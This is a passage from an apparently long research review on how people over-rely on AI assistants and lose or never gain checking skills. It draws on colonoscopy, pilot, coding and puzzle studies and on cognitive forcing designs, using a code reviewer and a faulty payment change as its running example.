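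The account explains why explanations often fail to help, but it fits Bansal's result less well. If checking an explanation takes no less effort than doing the task, people should ignore it, and overreliance should not change. But Bansal's participants accepted more wrong answers when they were given explanations. Chen's participants did not rush past the text, either. They spent ten to twelve seconds on each case with a written rationale, compared with six or seven with only a verdict, yet they followed more of the bad advice. People also seem to treat the existence of an explanation as evidence that the answer is right. Mitchell and colleagues describe similar shortcuts among users of generative AI, who take fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy.

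Unlike in most work, every wrong answer in the mazes also had a visible flaw, such as a line through a wall. Each statement in the assistant's explanation of the payment change is true, but the explanation leaves out the case that makes the change dangerous. To make the flaw similarly visible, the assistant could run the code against a provider that takes the payment and then stops responding, and the reviewer could count the charges. She could check that in seconds, but an assistant that has overlooked the case won't run this test unprompted, so she has to know enough to ask for it.

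### Bias or good sense?

People can sensibly copy the verdicts of an assistant they have always found to be right, as Trattner observes, although the term "automation bias" implies a mistake in reasoning. In his formal model, people are less likely to check an assistant the more reliable it seems. Shaw and Nave also write that surrendering to the AI is not inherently irrational.

The chatbot in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still averaged about 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for those working alone. In Chen's study, anyone who had copied every one of the AI's verdicts would have scored 80 percent, higher than either group scored with any version of the AI's help. If the aim is simply to get the most answers right, these participants deferred too little.

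A supervisor has a different aim. Approving everything would also get most answers right, but it would catch no faults. What matters is how the cost of checking compares with the harm it prevents. One can write the cost–benefit account as a rule for when a check is worthwhile:

chance of a fault × chance that the check finds it × cost of letting it through > cost of the check

In the running example, 5 percent of changes are faulty and a check takes 12 minutes. If a check finds half the faults, checking saves time overall when a missed fault would create more than eight hours of work. Handling the refunds and complaints from a wave of double charges would easily take that long. If the agent improves until only 1 percent of its changes are faulty, the threshold rises to 40 hours. So it can be right to check less as a system improves, at least for changes that could do little damage.

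But the company pays for the refunds, while checking takes the reviewer's own time. If nobody traces the double charge back to her, skipping the check may make sense for her even though it is a bad choice for her employer. Instructions to be careful may have so little effect partly because they don't change these incentives. Rewards do change them, and people accepted less wrong advice in the mazes when right answers paid more, and in the puzzles when payment was combined with feedback.

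This reasoning doesn't justify all of the deference. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who received neither payment nor feedback averaged 50 percent with the unreliable chatbot and 42 percent without it. Those who received both averaged 63 percent with it and 64 percent without it. They had become good enough on their own that the chatbot was no longer worth following so often, but they still accepted more than half of its wrong answers. Misjudging effort also can't explain why some students on the simulated spacecraft acted on a diagnosis after gathering all the evidence against it, if they understood that evidence.

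This evidence suggests that people are fairly sensible about how much to rely on an AI but much worse at judging when to rely on it. Participants in the first puzzle experiment did distinguish a little between right and wrong answers, rejecting 20 percent of the wrong ones and 7 percent of the right ones. That is far too little for oversight, and a supervisor can only do better if she has some independent reason to doubt an answer.

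Those grounds come from knowing the work, and checking helps her keep that knowledge. The rule for when to check leaves out this benefit and considers only the fault she might find today. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who had stopped evaluating what the AI gave them. One had used it for database and server code of a kind they had never written, and it "started changing a ton of things at once", so the student could hardly tell whether it was on the right track. Some of the students who got stuck asked the AI for more help instead of going back to repair their understanding. By then they had little choice but to defer to the AI, because they could not judge its work themselves.

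## Lost skill and skill never acquired

Suppose two reviewers each approve code that can charge a customer twice. One has reviewed payment code for fifteen years and would once have caught the error. The other joined last year and has worked with an AI assistant since her first day, so she has never had to learn that a payment can go through even when the reply gets lost. The senior reviewer has lost a skill, which is called deskilling, while the junior reviewer never acquired it, which researchers call never-skilling.

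Testing people before and after an assistant is introduced can reveal deskilling but would miss never-skilling, because beginners' scores usually rise, only less than they would have without the assistant. Detecting that shortfall requires a comparison group that learned the work unaided. The remedies may also differ, since experienced reviewers can refresh what they once knew, while beginners have to learn it from the start.

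The second premise of the case for questioning assistants is that answer-first assistance weakens evaluative skill. This covers both losing a skill (deskilling) and never acquiring it (never-skilling). The evidence on deskilling comes mainly from studies of experienced doctors and pilots. Most of the evidence on never-skilling comes from randomised experiments, which are better at establishing causes but rarely last more than an hour.

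### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the colon with a camera and looks for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can develop into cancer, and removing them can prevent it. An AI detection system analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed, so the rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on the doctor's skill.

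Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared detection rates at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, the centres used AI for only some colonoscopies. In those done without it, the doctors found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. If the whole drop came from the doctors, then in about one patient in 17 they were missing adenomas they would have found before.

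Yuichi Mori, the senior author, pointed out that this could also change the meaning of earlier trials, which had found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI than without it. If the doctors in those trials had already grown used to AI, their unaided work may have been worse than normal, which would have made AI look more helpful than it is.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects other researchers' objections to the finding. Patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. The study included only 19 doctors. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues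 find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

The point about advanced growths is weaker than it sounds, because they are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a decline. The difference between the patients is a more serious problem. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies done with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the earlier period. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

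Even if unaided performance did fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The later period lasted about three months, which is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose the ability to recognize polyps. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes the researchers' explanation that clinicians become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI. This describes a change in effort and attention, which might reverse as soon as a doctor gets used to working without AI again.

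### Two studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies from those rooms with 2,356 from the rooms without AI, matched so that the patients were similar. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the AI was installed got better at finding them without it, while the rest showed no significant change.

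The editorial that accompanied the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single centre, that none of the doctors were beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

A later letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed to a table in the study's supplement showing that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from dangerous polyps with trivial ones. But an invasive cancer is harder to overlook than a small polyp, so another possibility is that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite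 the matching. In that case, the steady detection rate in those rooms may be partly due to this difference in patients.

The third study had a more direct design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies per doctor in each phase, and the total was 5,013. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which does not require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

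The doctors found such a polyp in 29.7 percent of colonoscopies before they had AI, 31.5 percent with it and 30.0 percent after they lost access to it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. The rate for the six experienced doctors hardly changed, at 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. Neither group's rate after losing AI differed significantly from its rate before having it.

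These figures do not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error, converted from the study's odds ratios, includes both a fall to about 23 percent and a rise to about 31 percent. That nearly rules out a decline as large as the Polish one, but not a decline of five points. The plausible range for the less experienced doctors is wider, from about 27 to 39 percent, partly because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The individual results are not very informative, because six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

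The less experienced doctors were also still learning. On average, about 17 months passed between their first phase and their last, and someone who does colonoscopies for that long should improve with or without AI. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked without AI over the same period, so it cannot show whether AI helped or slowed their training. A flat or slightly rising score is compatible with never-skilling, because the doctors might have improved more without AI.

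### What could reconcile the three

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of relying on the AI's box might impair unaided work while the AI is in use and then disappear. But the Japanese doctors also had AI in half of their rooms throughout, and their unaided work didn't suffer. For timing to explain all three results, the decline would have to appear in the first few months and fade over three years.

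The size of the polyps may matter too. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one excluded those under 5 millimetres. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss more tiny polyps, only the Polish rate would fall. That would also fit the Polish study's finding of no significant fall in the detection of advanced growths. Doctors disagree about how much the tiniest polyps matter, so even a real loss of skill might do little harm.

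Alternatively, much of the size of the Polish result may be due to differences between the patients and to chance. This is the simplest explanation, and neither of the other two studies contradicts it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence for harm from reliance comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Together, the three studies make a large and permanent loss among experienced doctors unlikely, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

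The colonoscopy studies are also a mild test of the premise, because the doctor still steers the camera and searches the colon while the AI draws a box on the screen the doctor is already watching. A reviewer who reads summaries instead of code has given up far more of the work.

### Pilots who no longer navigate

Aviation is a closer comparison because flight computers have taken over whole tasks from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator while the researchers switched different automated systems on and off.

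The pilots had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble with the mental work that the computers normally make unnecessary. All of them had trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none had kept it up. Navigating this way, they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. In the hand-flying tests, the average altitude errors were under 1,000 feet.

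Casner and colleagues also disabled the cockpit's warning system without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. In one failure, every airspeed indicator showed the same wrong speed, so comparing them would not reveal the error. This resembles the double charge, where the tests pass, no alarm goes off, and the person has to notice that something doesn't make sense. The researchers saw frequent and significant problems in tasks that included recognising failures.

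Pilots whose minds had wandered less from the flight while the automation was on tended to do better on these tasks. This suggests that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep more of the skill than those who don't. But the evidence is weak because there were only 16 volunteers, and a good pilot might be both more attentive and better at navigating.

The study had no scores from when these pilots had just finished training, and no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand. The loss of skill is therefore an inference from what their training must have taught them. Casner and colleagues support it with a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and retested them after four months without flying. Hand control held up well, but memory for procedures and awareness of the aircraft's position deteriorated significantly, and the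 practice rules for pilots now reflect this difference. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, so their results may not apply to pilots who supervise an automated aircraft.

In a 2018 study described in Scientific American, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time their employer took the system away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

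Code review is mostly thinking, like the skills that faded in these examples, so a reviewer who stops reading code for years will plausibly get worse at it. But the examples involve older kinds of automation, and most of them tested how well people did a task rather than how well they checked work. The instrument failures are the main exception.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

The experiment on never-skilling closest to the running example is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request.

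Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. They had to find errors in code, work out what code did and explain concepts. Shen and Tamkin consider all three skills important for supervising AI. They left out writing code so that syntax errors would not affect the scores. In early pilots, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

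Those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who had not. The gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, about 77 percent of the people who worked without AI did better than the average person who worked with it.

The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to it. But everyone with the assistant completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

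The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they have a plausible explanation. The typical person working alone ran into three errors and had to resolve them, while the typical person with the assistant ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz later tested. The gap in finding errors is the most worrying part of the result for oversight, because a reviewer's job is to spot errors.

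Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
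| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People chose these patterns themselves, so the table is weak evidence for recommending one over another. Someone who asks about concepts may already be the stronger programmer, and someone who keeps asking the assistant to fix things may be struggling. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent figure comes from two people. Still, the average covers very different outcomes. Seven people asked only about concepts, and they scored about as well as those without AI in about the same time. The assistant apparently did them no harm, but it brought no clear benefit either.

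The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the difference would last, or whether people who had the assistant would catch up the next time they used Trio. The participants also had no job that depended on learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant, since agents leave people less to do. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

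### Giving up sooner

Shen and Tamkin's participants were learning something new. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, mostly on skills adults have already learned at school. In the first, people solved twelve fraction problems. One group had an assistant that already had the answers, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

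People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20 percent of them, compared with 11 percent. But the comparison was unfair, because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who were bad at fractions could meet that threshold with the assistant's help. About a quarter of the people working alone were left out of the analysis, compared with 3 percent of those with the assistant.

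The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions first. The gap shrank to six points, 71 percent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI answered 76 percent of the final questions correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the others answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent.

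In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done similarly well on the earlier test of easy fractions. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted to finish quickly may have both asked for answers and put less effort into the final problems.

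People who worked alone probably did better because they had warmed up on the earlier problems, and because people who had just received instant answers were less willing to work. Ten or fifteen minutes with a chatbot cannot make an adult forget fractions. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so giving up was more attractive than it would be in most jobs. The experiments are therefore better evidence about effort than about lost knowledge, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. Still, a reviewer who gives up easily when the assistant is down will miss errors that she knows how to find.

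Longer studies of learners suggest that some of the harm lasts. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. Another study followed chess students over 12 weeks of training. Some could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while the system controlled the help that others got. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the students with free access asked for help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They fell behind the other group, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference was still there weeks after training ended. Students told the researchers they knew that overusing the help was bad for their learning, but they asked for it anyway. Since both groups had AI, the result shows harm from help on demand rather than from AI itself.

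A manager would struggle to see such a loss in the work itself. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), the people who did best with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people), so results with AI would have misled an employer about who could work alone. After the unaided round, those who had used AI also rated their success higher than people who never had it, although they did not do reliably better. Still, people who rated themselves higher tended to do better (a correlation of 0.41).

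### A month of judging news

Only one of these studies repeatedly tested people over several weeks on telling true from false. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. Of the 105 people recruited, 67 completed all three sessions, held two weeks apart, and passed the attention checks.

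In each session, people first judged four items on their own. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that could look for signs of fakery. The chatbot also searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After judging those items again, they judged new ones without help.

The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But their accuracy on the new items that followed fell from session to session, and in week 4 it was 15.3 points lower than in week 0. The decline was almost entirely in recognising fakes. Participants mistook real items for fakes about as often as before, so in signal detection terms this was a loss of sensitivity and not just a shift in threshold.

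The headline figure comes from a test that people took right after using the chatbot. When they were tested at the start of each session, before using it, their accuracy fell by only 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, with a margin of error from a 15-point loss to a gain of almost 2. This is a better measure of the lasting effect on their skill because it excludes tiredness and any temporary habit of waiting for the chatbot. It shows that people learned little from a month of being corrected, but doesn't establish that they got worse.

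Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group doing the same task without AI. Participants may have done worse by the third session because they were bored with judging news or because the items were harder. If a group without AI had declined just as much, the chatbot would not be the cause. If such a group had improved with practice, the harm would be greater than the study suggests, because chatbot users would have both lost existing skill (deskilling) and missed the skill they would have gained from practice (never-skilling).

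About a quarter of the participants were sceptical of the chatbot at first but came to believe it was teaching them. One said in week 4 that it had taught them to cross-check sources. The group's results show no sign that such lessons carried over to new items.

### Results without harm

Other experiments have found that people can use AI without any measurable loss of skill. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a game in which they moved a square around a circular area to intercept objects worth different numbers of points. Some people got an AI's suggestions about where to go next only in the first half, some only in the second, some throughout and some never.

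The AI's suggestions raised scores while they were on the screen. When the researchers removed them halfway through, players showed no loss of skill and no extra learning compared with people who had never had them. The game lasted only 16 minutes, and players had to make every move themselves even when they followed the AI's advice, so they kept practising much of the skill. People who have a chatbot write a whole program get much less practice.

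Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found mixed results with logic puzzles. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in the right order, first without AI, then for 20 minutes with or without it, and then without it again. Each time participants asked for help, they learned the position of one object and lost a small fraction of a point. The deduction was almost twice as large for one group as for another.

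In the final round, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI and 87 for those whose help was expensive. Measuring only accuracy can therefore miss a loss, since an equally accurate reviewer who is a fifth slower would check fewer changes in a week.

People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking the AI improved more, although the effect was only just beyond the margin of error. The number of requests did not predict how much people improved. In an earlier puzzle study by several of the same researchers (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), heavy users of AI fell behind comparable people, while light users did not. People in both studies chose how much to rely on the AI, so neither result proves that thinking first caused the improvement.

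Writing fits the premise less well. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning not cheating* that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, despite putting in less effort. In a second experiment, people who were only shown an AI-written cover letter did as well as those who used the tool. They seem to have learned from a good example. People can therefore learn from a finished answer, at least when they can see what makes it good and imitate it. They would learn less from a tidy but faulty payment function, because what they most need to learn is what the code leaves out.

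Older tools also give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved students' skills. They hypothesize that generative AI might have a different effect because it takes over composing ideas as well as calculating.

### Does the premise hold?

Nobody has shown that answer-first assistance weakens experts' ability to check work. The Polish colonoscopy study is the strongest direct evidence of a decline, but differences between patients or a temporary lapse of attention could explain much of that decline. The other two colonoscopy studies found no decline, though they could have missed a moderate one. The pilots and accountants are a better reason for concern, because they had handed over whole tasks for years and could no longer do some of them well. A senior reviewer who still reads the code while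 an assistant flags suspicious lines is in much the same position as the doctors. If she reads only the summaries, she is closer to the pilots who no longer navigate, and will probably lose some of what she knows.

The premise is better supported for novices. People tend to learn less from an unfamiliar task when an assistant does it for them, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the gap was widest in finding errors. The chess study suggests that such a gap can last for weeks after training. But the harm depends on how people use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations or hints did about as well as those without AI, and the writing experiments found a benefit. The premise should therefore be that assistance weakens the skill when it replaces the thinking that would have built it.

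None of these experiments followed new reviewers through months of real work with an answer-first assistant and then tested them without it on code with known faults. Until someone does this, a company cannot assume that its junior reviewers will become as good as its senior ones just by doing the job. As in the plants Bainbridge described, any gap in skill may stay hidden while the senior reviewers are still there.

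## Making people think before they see the answer

A company that wants its junior reviewers to learn and its senior ones to stay alert could change what the assistant shows them, and when. The best-known way to do this is a cognitive forcing function, a feature of a task or interface that makes people reason before they can accept an answer. For example, a reviewer might have to write down her own verdict before she reads the assistant's.

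Most experiments on such features measure whether people accept fewer wrong answers while the AI is helping them. A few also test people afterwards without the AI, and the two results don't always agree.

### A pause borrowed from medicine

Doctors sometimes recognise a familiar pattern, settle on a diagnosis and stop looking, even though they know enough to get the case right. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that studies implicate cognitive factors in most diagnostic errors, although most research on doctors' thinking used experiments and simulations. One response is to teach doctors about common biases. Another is a forcing function, which acts at the moment of decision and may be a checklist, a pause known as a diagnostic time-out, or a requirement to rule out an alternative first. Aviation has similar devices, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing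 Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

The medical results are mixed. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports that reflective reasoning roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis among doctors in their first two years of specialist training. But *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites an experiment by Sherbino in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

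O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a checklist called SLOW. Its questions covered whether doctors were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors with the checklist got an average of 2.8 out of ten tricky cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. The trial was small because three-quarters of the 300 volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers. In separate interviews, doctors said the checklist made them more thoughtful. But those who had it in the trial did not take significantly longer, so they may simply have clicked through it. A reviewer could likewise tick a box marked "I have considered the risks" without considering them.

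### Three ways to delay the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI. They suspected that people form a general impression of how good an AI is and then stop evaluating its individual explanations. If so, better explanations would help little unless something made people think about them.

Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest, which contained little carbohydrate.

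The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed data from 199. Most of those excluded had kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. The researchers tested three forcing designs. In the first, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button. In the second, people made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could revise. In the third, people had to wait 30 seconds while shown a message that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence, or had no AI.

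| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. They did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

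Forcing also did not improve results over all the meals combined. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that it also makes people follow right advice less often. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people agreed with it on about 67 percent of meals with forcing and 72 percent without. Agreement with wrong advice fell by 16 points and agreement with right advice by only about 5, so forcing did more than make people reject advice in general. Their ability to tell wrong advice from right, measured by the signal detection statistic d′, rose from roughly 0.2 to roughly 0.5, which is still poor.

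Buçinca and her co-authors also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2 to 11 percent among people high in this trait, but only from 3 to 6 percent among the rest, an increase that could be chance. They conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the high group gained 21 points and the low group 17, both clearly beyond chance.

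A delay may help because it makes it harder for people to save effort by skipping the thinking. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that it may also give them a chance to recall other possibilities before the AI's answer dominates. In either case, forcing can only draw on what the person already knows. A pause gives the senior reviewer time to remember how payments fail, but it doesn't help the junior reviewer, who never learned this.

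### Deciding first and deferring anyway

Later tests on medical decisions were less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of violence-risk decisions in psychiatry (n = 373) in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who are less inclined to enjoy effortful thinking (low "need for cognition").

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI that gradually failed. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing. Its accuracy was 90 percent on the first ten recordings, then fell to 60 percent, 50 percent and finally zero. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they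 listened, while the others gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

People's accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, where every error meant agreeing with the AI, people who had decided before seeing its verdict followed it 48 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 35 percent for the others. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but it is no evidence that making people decide first helps.

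The people who decided first made initial verdicts that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they lost confidence in them and gave up right answers when the AI disagreed. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned, unprompted, that the AI had got worse. The sharp drop to zero is unrealistic, and in the last block the researchers also paired the sounds with the wrong visual displays, which may have confused people. Even so, the result shows that independent judgement offers little protection if people abandon it as soon as the AI disagrees.

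For code review, this strengthens the case for settling disagreements by running a test, since a reviewer who is only invited to revise a correct verdict may give it up. Her initial verdicts are useful in any case, because if the company plants some known errors, it can use those verdicts to measure how well she does unaided without switching the assistant off.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

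Another way to make people think is to give them the answer but only part of the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution, with either a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

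People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full explanation. As in the meal experiment, explanations were more helpful to people high in need for cognition.

This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made a wrong answer much easier to detect. If a full explanation lets people check a path quickly, removing part of it gives them more work but no better reason to doubt the answer. Partial explanations may be more useful where a full one mainly reassures people, as in the payment change, but neither experiment tested that. The paper's summary also doesn't report any test of whether people who filled in missing steps did better alone later.

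### Does thinking first teach anything?

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) directly tested whether people learned. Participants saw two meals and said which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up three times with different meals, first to test what people already knew, then with some form of help, and later without help.

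The researchers ran three experiments with 251, 268 and 221 people. Each compared one form of AI help with two kinds of feedback that people got after answering without AI. With one kind, people learned only whether their answer was right, and with the other they also saw the explanation. The explanations had the same wording in the AI help and the feedback.

The scores below show how much of the gap between the first test and a perfect result people closed, on average. Going from 60 to 80 percent correct, for example, closes half the gap and scores 0.5. (If someone got worse, the score is negative and shows the share of the original result that they lost.)

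| AI help | Gain with help | Gain later, without help | Later gain after right-or-wrong feedback | Later gain after feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own decision, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved decisions while people were using it. But people who first decided for themselves and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than they did from being told whether they were right. When the AI gave only the explanation, people learned about as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. This last result replicated.

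Gajos and Mamykina expected people to learn from deciding first, and they offer several possible reasons why that didn't happen. People may pay more attention to feedback on their own answer than to optional advice from an AI. They may also have accepted or rejected the recommendation without working out how the explanation supported it. This suggests another possible reason why forcing reduced overreliance in the 2021 meal experiment. People may have reflected more on what they already knew and trusted it more, without taking in anything new.

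People who get an explanation without a recommendation have to work out which answer it supports before they can use it. For example, "Avocados are a significant source of fat" helps only once someone has looked for the avocado. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation, where Dey and colleagues had found that people learned more about a route from a map showing their location than from the same map with arrows telling them where to turn, though both versions guided them equally well.

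The AI in these experiments was always right, so the results cannot show whether people would have caught its mistakes. The last test also came only minutes after the help. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the recommended answer in the other AI designs, which may account for part of the difference. People high in need for cognition again gained more, 0.39 compared with 0.26 for the rest.

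What people learned was also fairly simple. Applying a fact about avocados to another meal is easier than noticing that a payment function ignores a case nobody has mentioned. But the junior reviewer does lack a similar fact, that a provider may take a payment even if its reply gets lost. An assistant could tell her this and leave her to decide what it means for the change.

### Naming the likely mistake

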